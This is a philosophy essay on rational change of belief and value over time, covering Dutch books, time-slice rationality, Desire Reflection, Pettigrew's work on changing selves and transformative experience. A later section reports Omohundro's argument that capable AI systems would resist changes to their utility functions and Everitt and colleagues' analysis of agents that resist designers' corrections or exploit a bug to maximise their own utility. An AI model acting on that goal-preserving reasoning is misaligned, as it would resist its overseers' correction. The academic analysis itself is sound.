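When the bettor sells her ticket for $40, she disagrees with her earlier self about how likely it is to pay $100 rather than nothing, and the harvest will decide which it pays. But no later event will show whether the collector's picture was really worth $110 or $30.

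It is hard to design a ticket that would settle what the picture is really worth. A ticket that pays $1 if the picture is "really worth more than $50" is useless because nobody could ever tell whether it had won. A ticket that pays if she values the picture at more than $50 next month can be settled, but it tests her predictions about herself. She can value the picture at $110 today, be certain that she will value it at $30 next month, and consistently refuse to pay anything for the ticket. A ticket that pays if the picture fetches more than $50 at auction tests her beliefs about other buyers. A contract to deliver the picture settles only who owns it.

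This matters most when the agent can see the change coming. A bettor with a credence of 0.6 who is sure that it will be 0.4 tomorrow can also be sophisticated and refuse to buy the ticket for $60. She then loses nothing, but there is still something odd about her. She expects to have a different opinion tomorrow about the same harvest, and unless she thinks something will interfere with her judgement, it is hard to see why she does not hold that opinion already. The collector who decides not to buy the picture does not face this problem. She wants it today and expects not to want it next month, and neither attitude implies that the other is mistaken. (Some philosophers think that present values should nevertheless match expected future ones, but that would need a separate argument.)

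The comparison between the two prices is also less secure for values than for credences. Credences have a fixed scale, because a $100 ticket on something certain is worth $100 both today and tomorrow. The collector's prices only compare the picture with money, so her price would also have fallen from $110 to $30 if she had valued the picture as before but each dollar had come to matter about 3.7 times as much to her. The dealer would make the same profit in that case, even though the collector's attitude to the picture had not changed.

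Many changes of value also give nobody an opportunity to trade. The grower might change her mind every week about whether her daughter should take over the vineyard, but a trader could exploit this only if he could sell her the takeover and buy it back, which he cannot do. He could sell her tickets that pay money if the takeover happens, but what she would pay for them would depend on how likely she thought it was, not on whether she wanted it.

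The trades cannot be said to dramatise an inconsistency that exists anyway, as Skyrms said bets on beliefs do. His bettor valued the same dollar in two ways at once, whereas the collector values the same picture in two ways at different times, and whether this is a fault is what is in dispute. To avoid exploitation, she must still have no cyclic preferences at any one time and must take foreseeable changes into account when she trades, but these requirements do not determine how her values may change over time.

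### Whether a loss over time shows irrationality

Some philosophers doubt that a sure loss over time shows irrationality, even for changes in belief. David Christensen argued in 1991 that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from any two people whose credences differ. If a husband has a credence of 0.6 in a dry harvest and his wife has a credence of 0.4, the bookmaker can sell him a $100 ticket for $60 and buy an identical ticket from her for $40. The couple lose $20 whatever happens. They have made the same two trades as the bettor, one each. Nobody concludes that the husband or the wife is irrational, or that they have to agree about the weather.

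Christensen also used the example of the drug that will make someone confident she can fly, which counts against Reflection. Hedden reports in *Time-Slice Rationality* that Christensen thought such counterexamples also cast doubt on the Dutch book argument for conditioning. The Dutch book argument for Reflection uses the same bets, with a fact about the agent's future credence as the evidence. Hedden adds that Rachael Briggs has tried to defend the argument for conditioning but not the one for Reflection, and that Anna Mahtani has replied to her.

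A drug could have the same effect on values. Suppose the collector owns a portrait worth $10 to her, and a drug will make it worth $100 to her tomorrow. A dealer could buy it today for $10 and sell it back tomorrow for $100. She would be wise not to sell it today, and perhaps to leave her money with a friend so that she can't spend it under the drug's influence, but she has no reason to start caring more about the portrait now.

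Hedden draws a more general conclusion, which he calls time-slice rationality. On this view, the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and she should treat her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes as she treats her beliefs about other people's. In one of his arguments, a machine destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what each copy ought to believe just from the evidence she has. If so, what rationality requires should not depend on who is the same person as whom.

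Another of Hedden's arguments starts from the idea that being rational means being sensible from one's own present perspective. He borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius, in which guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories with false ones of the mountains when she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains and is certain of her route on the way. Once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5, since she would now have the same memories either way. She has learned nothing new about her route, so conditioning would leave her certain. Hedden concludes that her past certainty does not constrain what she should believe now.

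On this view, the nobleman at 20 and the nobleman at 60 are like two people who work against each other, and both can be rational. Hedden also denies that a bad sequence of choices shows that the agent is irrational. He holds that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. The young nobleman cannot make his older self's decision, so he cannot now decide that neither donation will take place. He therefore hasn't failed to take an option he ought to have taken. Gustafsson answers a similar point by saying that money pumps are meant to expose faulty preferences, not a faulty first choice. That answer works here only if the nobleman's preferences have a structural fault, and it is hard to find one at either age.

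DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's time-slice rationality to reject both arguments from Dutch books over time and the requirement that people's choices fit their earlier plans. He stresses that time-slice rationality is a standard of what counts as winning. A critic therefore cannot refute it just by adding up an agent's lifetime losses, because whether that total is the right measure is part of the disagreement.

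The view does not make every change of mind acceptable. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without new evidence. He compares Frank with a conference of physicists who defend different interpretations. The usual reaction is that only Frank is irrational, because a person has to agree with himself over time, while colleagues don't have to agree with each other. Hedden instead explains the difference by their evidence, which varies among the physicists but stays the same for Frank. He thinks the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs, whether one person has it at different times or different people have it.

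We can criticise a fickle collector in this way only if the evidence also determines what she ought to want. Hedden has since accepted a similar view, that each body of evidence permits only one rational set of ultimate preferences (preferences between complete possible worlds). He favours a stronger version, in which that set is the same whatever the evidence. On the stronger version, anyone whose ultimate preferences differ on two days was irrational on at least one of them. But it also implies that whenever two people's ultimate preferences differ, at least one of them is irrational, which is very hard to believe. Without a claim like Hedden's, a believer in time-slice rationality has no grounds to criticise the collector.

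Defenders of norms over time reply that an agent is more than a series of moments. Reasoning takes time, and someone who abandoned every line of thought halfway through would seem to be reasoning badly, even if her attitudes were fine at every moment. Hedden is open to norms for processes like reasoning, as long as they are justified by norms about single moments. For example, a process might be good because it tends to give people better attitudes at each later time.

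A more practical defence starts from what people need to get things done. Ferrero, in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, lists three features of agents who live through time. Their opportunities and abilities are limited, so they have to make progress in stages and in the right order. Deliberation takes time and effort, and the conditions for it vary. Their principles, and what they want and care about, may also change. These are good reasons to value some stability. The lawyer, for example, would not have qualified if she had reconsidered her career every morning.

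But this defence is a stronger argument against frequent changes than against change itself. It gives the lawyer little reason to keep wanting a partnership after her illness, since training as a teacher also takes years and she can complete it. Its strength also depends on what else a person wants. Someone whose projects all took less than a week could reverse her values every week and lose very little.

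## Whether present values should match expected future values

A collector who expects to lose interest in a picture can protect her money by not buying it, but there may still be something wrong with wanting it today. The martingale condition implies that a bettor who expects to be less confident of a dry harvest tomorrow should be less confident already. If the same holds for values, the collector should already care less about the picture, and a young lawyer who knows she will stop wanting a partnership should stop wanting it now.

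### What learning does to desirability

Even when an agent only learns facts, her desirabilities do not satisfy the martingale condition in its simplest form. Suppose a wine merchant may buy a grower's whole crop. Tomorrow the grower will learn whether he is solvent or nearly bankrupt, which she thinks equally likely. If he is solvent, he will buy with probability 0.8, and the sale will be worth 10 to her. If he is nearly bankrupt, he will buy with probability 0.2, and the sale will be worth 0 because he will never pay. If he does not buy, she will sell to the local cooperative, and that sale will be worth 3 whether or not the merchant is solvent.

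| | Now | If solvent | If nearly bankrupt | Average of the later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the sale, P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Desirability of the sale, V | 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| P × V | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Desirability of the tautology | 5.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The sale has a desirability of 8 today, but she can expect it to have a desirability of 5 tomorrow without making a mistake. News of a sale would also be evidence that the merchant was solvent, raising her credence in his solvency from 0.5 to 0.8, so she values the news at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. When she forecasts tomorrow's desirability, she doesn't have that evidence, so she has to weight solvency and insolvency equally.

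The product P × V does satisfy the condition, and this holds for any proposition A and any set of possible lessons E₁, …, Eₙ of which she will learn exactly one. After she learns Eᵢ, her credence in A is P(A given Eᵢ) and its desirability is V(A and Eᵢ). Today's expectation of the product is therefore

Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × P(A given Eᵢ) × V(A and Eᵢ) = Σᵢ P(A and Eᵢ) × V(A and Eᵢ) = P(A) × V(A)

where the last step is Jeffrey's averaging rule. The tautology has a credence of 1, so its desirability satisfies the condition without being multiplied by anything. In Demski's picture of propositions as arrows, today's arrow for the sale is the average of tomorrow's two possible arrows, but its slope, which is the desirability, is not the average of their slopes.

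The calculation assumes that the value of each world stays the same while she learns. If she reset the tautology's value to 0 each day, the product would be 0.5 × (8 − 5.5) = 1.25 today, but its expected value tomorrow would be 0.32. For a derived change on a fixed scale, the condition is a theorem that follows from the averaging rule and conditioning. The agent does not need any special attitude to her future self.

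A fundamental change is different because it changes the values of the worlds themselves. Suppose the lawyer now values a partnership at 80, even if she will later become disenchanted and value it at only 20. To satisfy the condition, she would already have to value "a partnership, followed by disenchantment" at 20. The redescription of her change as learning assumed that she does, but Jeffrey's axioms don't require it.

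### Finding a common scale

Comparing present and later values also requires a common scale. Suppose someone is equally likely to end up preferring A to B by 1 unit or B to A by 1 unit. On average, the options tie. Multiplying the second utility function by 10 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but the average now puts B ahead by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Anyone averaging values across time therefore has to explain what makes a unit of value at one time equal to a unit at another.

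One proposal is to give every utility function the same range, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects it because a person could then raise the value of her ordinary life just by imagining something terrible. If the lawyer values a partnership, her best outcome, at 80, teaching at 60, and her present job, her worst outcome, at 0, then teaching is rescaled to 0.75. If she then thinks of being disbarred, which she values at −80, teaching rises to 140/160, or 0.875. The proposal also assumes that nobody can come to care more or less about everything.

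Measuring value in prices avoids that assumption, but it assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to the agent at both times. The collector's price for her picture could fall just because money came to matter more to her.

Shared reference outcomes seem more promising, since people rarely change their minds about everything. Pettigrew adapts this idea from Jacob Ross, who uses it to compare moral theories. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job in conservation. She now values conformity only a little more than directing her own work, but police work would probably teach her to value conformity more. Even if she would care about chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as she does now, a complete outcome includes her job as well as her ice cream, so its value would have changed. At most, the difference that chocolate makes to an outcome's value would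 stay the same.

A constant difference fixes the scale's unit but not its zero. The zero often does not matter, but it does here because Aneri's choice determines which later self she will have. Adding 5 to every utility she would have as a police officer would leave her preferences as an officer unchanged, but it would raise the average value of joining the police and of no other option.

Pettigrew's own solution compares changes in value with differences in value. Suppose the lawyer judges that a partnership has lost as much value for her as the old gap between teaching and her present job, which was 60. She also judges that teaching has gained as much as the old gap between the partnership and teaching, which was 20. The partnership now stands at 20 and teaching at 80, and these two figures fix the unit and the zero. The method assumes that she remembers how strongly she used to want things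 and can compare those feelings with her present ones. That seems possible for a recent change but doubtful for one forty years ago, and much harder for a change that has not happened yet.

No such comparison is necessary if all of a person's evaluations are estimates of one unknown quantity. Pettigrew considers the view that there is a single correct utility function and that a person's values are her expectations of it. In his example, Effie is 20 and thinks the correct value of being a soldier is equally likely to be 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will be 90% confident of one answer or the other, so she will value it at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. These average 5, as the martingale condition requires.

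Pettigrew proves a general version of this result. An act's present value equals its expected later value if the agent's credences satisfy the martingale condition and she does not treat facts about the world as evidence about which utility function is correct. He weights the later values by their probabilities on the supposition that she performs the act. Weighting the grower's later values in the same way, by their probabilities given a sale, gives 8 rather than 5. The proof applies only where there is a correct utility function to estimate. An agent whose fundamental utilities will change needs a different reason to defer to her later ones.

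### Desire Reflection

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) calls this condition Desire Reflection. It requires that a proposition's desirability today equal today's expectation of its desirability at any later time. He takes no position on whether desirabilities at different times are comparable, and requires only that some permissible choice of scales make the equation true. The principle is therefore fairly weak. If an agent might later prefer A to B or B to A, some choice of scales will fit whatever preference she has between them now, but no choice will fit a present preference that she is certain to reverse.

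Desire Reflection allows foreseeable changes of taste. Someone can prefer bananas to oranges today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow, as long as she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for that lunch and knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it.

Arntzenius first supports the principle with a money pump in which someone pays 10 cents to switch a future order from orange juice to coffee and another 10 cents to switch it back. He concedes that a person who foresaw the second switch could refuse the first trade, but he still finds such a foreseeable reversal "deeply worrying", as he does cyclic preferences. But cyclic preferences conflict at a single time, and the preferences in the money pump do not, so the comparison gives little support to the principle.

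His better argument is for a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids only violations that result from conditioning on evidence. If a friend has the same utilities as you, started with the same credences and has since learned more, you should take his advice even if he can't tell you what he knows. If your later self differs from you only in having learned more, she is in the same position as this friend, so you should accept her judgement of your options too.

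Arntzenius uses the weak principle against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to choice. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. The desirability of taking A alone is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and that of taking both is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. Later, when she no longer remembers what she chose, she sees what is in box A. Whether it holds $10 or nothing, she will then hope that she took both, because both boxes together always contain $1 more than A alone. She knows in advance that she will hope this, yet she now prefers to take A alone.

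Arntzenius traces the problem to conditional credences. The martingale condition applies to Mary's credence that box A is full, but not to the conditional credence that Jeffrey's theory uses, which is her credence that box A is full given that she takes it alone. Causal decision theorists use only the unconditional credence here. Before and after looking, they prefer to take both boxes, so they satisfy the principle.

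Schwarz replied in a blog post, *Desire Reflection* (2008), that the same thing happens in an ordinary lottery. Suppose a $1 ticket gives Mary an even chance of winning $1,000, and an administrative error gives her a 0.0001 chance of winning without one. She sensibly buys a ticket. Later she learns whether she won but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she will then hope that she didn't pay the dollar. Schwarz concludes that it can be rational to do something even when one is certain to hope later that one didn't do it.

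He instead defends the principle that the desirability of A, on the supposition that its later desirability will be x, should be x. He uses Jeffrey and Joyce's definition of conditional desirability. The grower satisfies this principle, since a sale that she will value at 10 tomorrow is a sale to a solvent merchant, and she values such a sale at 10 today.

The lottery does not refute the argument from the well-informed friend. A friend who had looked in box A could advise Mary before she chose, but nobody could know whether she had won the lottery before she decided whether to buy a ticket. Arntzenius can therefore still object to the way Jeffrey's theory evaluates choices. The lottery and the grower's sale do show that the desirability of news need not match its expected later desirability. More importantly for changes of value, the friend in the argument has the same utilities as the person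 he advises, so the argument gives nobody a reason to defer to a later self who wants different things.

### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows their song will make him want to steer towards them and to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Desire Reflection requires his present preferences to match the ones he expects to have at every later time. He violates it because he now prefers sailing home but expects to prefer steering towards the Sirens while they sing. He could not satisfy the principle by changing his present preference, because he also expects to be glad a week later that he sailed on, and no present preference can match both later ones.

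Ulysses seems entirely rational. The song will change his desires without giving him evidence that the Sirens' island is a good place to land, so he doesn't violate the weak principle. His case resembles Christensen's example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly.

The Russian nobleman is a harder case because his later judgement may be sound. Parfit (1973) tells the original version in *Later selves and moral principles*. A young socialist will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse. Parfit contrasts him with Odysseus and with a smoker who asks a friend not to give him cigarettes. Temptation and addiction cloud judgement, but the nobleman may be clear-headed when, in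 middle age, he asks his wife to release him.

If the nobleman is certain that his ideals will fade, Desire Reflection implies that he should already prefer to keep the land. Yet he has no evidence that the peasants will need it less or that his ideals are mistaken. If he expected to discover that such gifts ruin the people who receive them, he should want to give less today. But merely expecting to stop caring about the peasants doesn't seem to be a reason to stop now. The weak principle is consistent with this because it does not apply to his change.

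Pettigrew shows that knowing a change in values will be rational does not settle whether present values should match the future ones, even for people who think that values are estimates of a correct utility function. In his example, Franklin would rather give part of his pension to health charities than to educational ones, but knows that at retirement he will prefer the educational ones. Franklin thinks both preferences are reasonable, and so is the way he will move from one to the other.

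Pettigrew compares him with someone whose evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. She starts at 0.45 and knows that she will drift to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. Her later credence is no better informed than her present one, so she need not adopt it early. The example assumes that evidence can permit more than one credence, which Hedden denies. If Pettigrew is right, a later attitude can be rational and rationally reached even though the present attitude need not match it. The point is stronger for changes in fundamental utility, since a later utility function need not be better informed about anything.

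### Which values to act on

The nobleman still has to decide whether to sign, and Aneri has to decide which job to take. They could defer to the values they expect to have, act on their present ones, or weigh them all together. Suppose Aneri now values conservation work at 6 and police work at 3. If she joins the police, she will come to value police work at 7. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. The table shows the result of each policy, assuming her present and future values can be measured on a common scale.

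| Values she acts on | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later values only | 7 | 6 | Police |
| Present values only | 3 | 6 | Conservation |
| Present and later values equally | 5 | 6 | Conservation |

A person's later self has to live with her decision, which is some reason to choose what that later self will like. But people can come to approve of almost anything once it has changed them. Pettigrew's character Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. In three months the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that child, would not exchange it for any other, and so will be glad she didn't wait, but this is no reason to conceive now. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses the same problem in public policy. Governments sometimes "nudge" people towards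 choices that those people are supposed to approve of by their own standards, but a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

Sometimes a person's later self will disapprove of whatever he chooses. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he does not. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to prudence. Suppose that as a husband the man would value marriage at 4 and single life at 6, while as a bachelor he would value single life at 5 and marriage at 7. If each self's view of the other life doesn't count, the comparison is between 4 and 5, and he should stay single. This gives a definite answer, but it requires a common scale for the values of two selves, at most one of whom will ever exist.

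The answer also depends on how far in the future the values are. Pettigrew's would-be novelist Chinara will care intensely about having written a book while she is writing it, but hardly at all once she has finished. If she defers to the values she will have after finishing, she should not start. Yet it seems reasonable for her to spend years working towards something she will value throughout those years.

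Acting on present values agrees with the common reaction to Deborah, Chinara and the young nobleman. A person who follows this policy need not ignore her future tastes, because she may care now about enjoying herself later. Pettigrew describes a pension scheme that offers Erik, for an extra £50, a trip at age ninety to a theme park full of frightening rides. He would love it today but probably not at ninety. If enjoyment is what he values, he can decline the offer on the basis of his present values.

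The policy is less attractive when the later self has a serious complaint. The nobleman at 60 will have to live for years under a decision he thinks is wrong, made by his younger self, who knew he would think so. Pettigrew also worries that people who consult only their present values become parochial, because they never have a reason to let themselves outgrow those values. A defender can answer that someone's present values may include wanting to remain open to change, but people who don't want this would still have no reason to remain open.

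**Weighing them together.** Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. She uses her present credences, because these should already take account of what she knows about her other credences. But she evaluates each possible course of events, s, by a weighted average of the utilities that her selves in s give it:

U(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ × Uᵢ(s)

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and may differ between selves and between courses of events. In Aneri's case, if her later self has a weight of α, police work scores 3 + 4α, while conservation always scores 6. She should join the police only if α is greater than 0.75. She can therefore give her later self substantial weight without approving of every change that would make her more contented.

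Pettigrew argues that a compromise between selves should be a weighted average of their values, because it should be no further from anyone's values than necessary. Suppose one self values the partnership at 80 and teaching at 60, and another values them at 20 and 60. If we plot each pair of values as a point on a graph and measure straight-line distance, a compromise of 50 and 70 is further from both selves than one of 50 and 60. Pettigrew proves that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self. The proof does not show that the selves should compromise at all, and the young nobleman will deny that his cynical successor's values should count.

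The averaging formula also does not determine the weights. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, spent years wanting to play in a band, but now cares only about studying physics. If every year of her life had the same weight, her abandoned ambition could outweigh her current one. But if past selves had no weight, it would be odd to feel any loyalty to what one used to care about.

The choice of weights also determines whether a person acts on a fixed utility function. If the weights don't depend on when she is choosing, neither does the average, so she would make all her decisions with one constant function even if her values kept changing. (Pettigrew notes this about the version with equal weights.) Suppose instead that whichever self is choosing gets a weight of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If the nobleman values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0 when he is young, and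 the reverse when he is old, then at age 20 giving it away scores 6 and keeping it scores 4, and at 60 the scores are reversed. His choices at the two ages still conflict, though by a smaller margin than the 10 to 0 he would have without averaging.

None of the three policies makes the martingale condition a general requirement on fundamental values. Someone who defers to her later values chooses as if she satisfied the condition, but she may still have the present values she is overruling. Under Pettigrew's proposal, Aneri still values police work at 3 while giving weight to a self who values it at 7.

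### Values nobody can assess beforehand

Any policy that relies on later values assumes that people can estimate them. The philosopher L. A. Paul denies this for what she calls transformative experiences. Such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes what she cares about. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) uses an offer from Dracula to become a vampire, which his charming followers all recommend. Paul argues that if a person can't know what a life would be like, she can't know how much she would value it, and so can't calculate its expected value in the usual way.

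Some critics reply that people can learn more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Paul answers that having a child may not be transformative for a person with that background. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. In their example, nobody can describe what is in a box, but everyone who looks inside has a good experience, so it would be rational to look.

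Pettigrew replies by treating the unknown value as another uncertainty. Suppose that among existing parents, 10% value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no reason to think herself unusual can adopt these percentages as her credences about how she would value it. Parenthood then has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should remain childless.

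Paul objects that this is an inauthentic way to choose, because a person should decide from her own point of view and not from statistics about strangers. Pettigrew answers that she consults the statistics only as evidence about her own values, which is different from replacing her moral opinions with other people's. That seems right, but the evidence may be poor. Sarah Moss argues that rational decisions require credences that amount to knowledge, and that statistics often fail to provide it. For example, half of all mothers might describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined pain relief might do so. A woman who does not know whether she will decline pain relief cannot know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50%.

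Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery instead. A person deciding whether to try durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, can ask how much she wants to find out what it tastes like. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out everything else that matters about the outcome. He argues that it is as arbitrary as deciding whether to have a child by considering only the moral or aesthetic value of doing so.

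According to the Encyclopedia, Paul argued in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties, when the difficulty was to understand them as herself. Paul also doubts that people can compare values across such large changes, and empirical evidence, for example about how disabled people judge their own welfare, indicates that these comparisons are hard to make. R. A. Briggs has proposed giving priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, without favouring her present preferences over her later ones. This would exclude the bachelor's opinion of marriage once he marries, but it would still require comparing his preferences at the remaining times.

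Testimony also has a limitation that better statistics would not remove. A parent who values parenthood at 10 may have discovered something about what she always wanted, or she may have come to want something new, and her figure would be the same either way. If it was a discovery, someone who thinks she resembles that parent has reason to raise her own present estimate. If it was a fundamental change, that person can learn from the figure what she would come to want, but she still has to decide how much that should count.

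## Whether an agent can endorse a change in its own values

Someone who uses her present values to decide how much weight to give her later values may conclude that they deserve none. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would reach this conclusion and so try to prevent changes to its utility function. Little in his argument depends on the agent being a machine. If the argument is sound, a rational agent has no reason to welcome a change in its fundamental utilities, even one it reached by careful reasoning.

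### Why a utility maximiser would keep its utility function

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By its original values this is worse than losing interest in books, because it will now work against what it used to want. An agent that could foresee such a change would try to prevent it. One can set out the reasoning in four premises:

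1. An agent chooses whatever does best by its present evaluations.
2. If its utility function changes, it will make its later choices by the new function.
3. By its present function, those choices will usually be worse than the ones it would otherwise have made.
4. Its present function is the final standard for judging those choices, and not an estimate that further thought might improve.

Therefore, the agent will usually choose to keep its utility function.

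Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might reward it for having a different function stored inside it. Storing the function might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting parts it will never use. Or the agent might deter attackers by acquiring a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. Each change is useful according to the agent's current utility function, so none conflicts with the fourth premise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result for agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures. It cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine could replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one.

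Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent endorses a change in its own values depends on how it evaluates the future. They compare three kinds of agent, each able to change its utility function at any time.

| Agent | Function it uses to judge the future | Does it allow for the change in its later choices? | What it does |
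|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It makes no difference | Adopts a function that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present function |

One example is a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and has no further reason to win. The realistic agent does not use it, because a successor whose utility was always at the maximum would play worse chess.

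Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicts, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this has drawbacks. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their corrections. If they intended its function to change as it learned more about what they value, it will prefer to become an agent that doesn't learn, because it treats its current function as final. This second result is odd, since learning what is valuable seems like something a rational agent would want to do. An agent with a fixed but unknown utility function, like the lawyer who tries a partnership for a year to find out whether she likes it, has no such reason to stop learning.

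### Trusting one's own reflection

A radical probabilist who extends the view to values rejects the fourth premise. She still chooses by her present evaluations but regards them as the result of her thinking so far.

Suppose she can choose between A, which she values at 5, and B, which she values at 4. If she reflects first, she will still value A at 5, but she is equally likely to value B at 8 or 0. She will then choose whichever she values more. Assume that reflection itself has no disutility and that all these values are on the same scale.

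| | If she comes to value B at 8 | If she comes to value B at 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice | B | A | |
| Its value, if she trusts the reflection | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Its value, if she regards the change as corruption | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Choosing A at once is worth 5. If she trusts the reflection, she should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 for it. If she regards it as corruption, she should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 to avoid it, because half the time it would lead her to choose B, which is worse by her present values.

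The two attitudes differ in how desirable B is to the agent, conditional on how she will come to value it. An agent who trusts the reflection values B at 8 on the supposition that she will come to value it at 8, and at 0 on the supposition that she will come to value it at 0. An agent who fears corruption values B at 4 on either supposition. Both value B at 4 now, so their preference between A and B does not show which attitude they have. The martingale condition does not distinguish them either, since each agent's current value of 4 is the average of her possible future values, 8 and 0.

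In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), Demski calls the trusting attitude endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if, supposing his opinion is r, hers is r too. Bob can be another person or Alice's later self, and the opinion can be a credence or an evaluation. Demski adds that a radical probabilist who endorses Bob's opinion may not adopt it when she hears it. Her conditional attitudes predict her reactions only on average, and hearing Bob's opinion may unexpectedly lead her to a different view.

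Trust also restricts the values she can hold now. If she trusted the reflection and were certain that it would raise her value for B to 8, she would already have to value B at 8, as Arntzenius's Desire Reflection requires.

She may also be unsure whether to trust the reflection. If her credence that it is trustworthy is t, reflecting first is worth 6.5t + 4.5(1 − t), or 4.5 + 2t, which exceeds 5 whenever t is above 1/4. Even a fairly suspicious agent should reflect in this case, because she would gain more from a trustworthy reflection than she would lose from an untrustworthy one.

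A defender of fixed utility functions can accept all of this. In Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility, B has a fixed value of either 8 or 0, and the agent does not know which until reflection reveals it. The example therefore shows that a utility maximiser can reject the fourth premise and keep a fixed function. The radical probabilist adds only that she can trust the reflection without saying what the 8 and the 0 are estimates of.

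### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent should never expect to do worse by getting free information before a decision. The grower in the first example, whose credence in a dry week was 0.7, could pick at once for a utility of 60 or wait for an expected utility of 73. If she had a perfect forecast, she would wait in a dry week and pick at once in a wet one, so her expected utility before seeing the forecast would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88.

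The proof compares deciding now with learning first. Someone who decides now has to choose one act for every possibility, so the best she can expect is the highest average value of any act. Someone who learns first can choose the best act for each thing she might learn, so she can expect the average of those best values. Learning first therefore can't have a lower expected value, and it has a higher one if anything she might learn would give her reason to choose differently.

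Good assumed that people learn by becoming certain of something. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to Jeffrey conditioning. Skyrms went further and treated learning as a black box. The agent need not know what happens inside it, as long as she defers to her later credences as Reflection requires. Conversely, Simon Huttegger has argued that an agent must meet a condition of this kind to regard a change of credence as learning.

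Suppose a glance at the sky will move the grower's credence in a dry week to 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. At 0.9 she will wait, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, and at 0.5 she will pick, with a utility of 60. If she trusts the glance, her expected utility from looking is 75.5, more than the 73 she would get by waiting without looking. If she thinks the glance will move her credence at random, she still expects 73 from waiting and 60 from picking, an average of 66.5. Her credence averages 0.7 in both cases, so, as with A and B, the benefit depends on whether she trusts each particular result and not just on the average.

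The theorem has limits even for beliefs. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that free information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it. Two growers might want to insure each other against hail, but if a public forecast reveals whose vineyard will be hit, the luckier one will no longer sign. Reflection on values can do similar harm if a law firm withdraws its offer on hearing that the lawyer is having doubts. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false in its general form and traces the failure to the proof's presuppositions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, propose that people should make their acts depend on the answer to a question, and that finding out the answer first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, considers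 how the theorem fares under other theories of rational choice.

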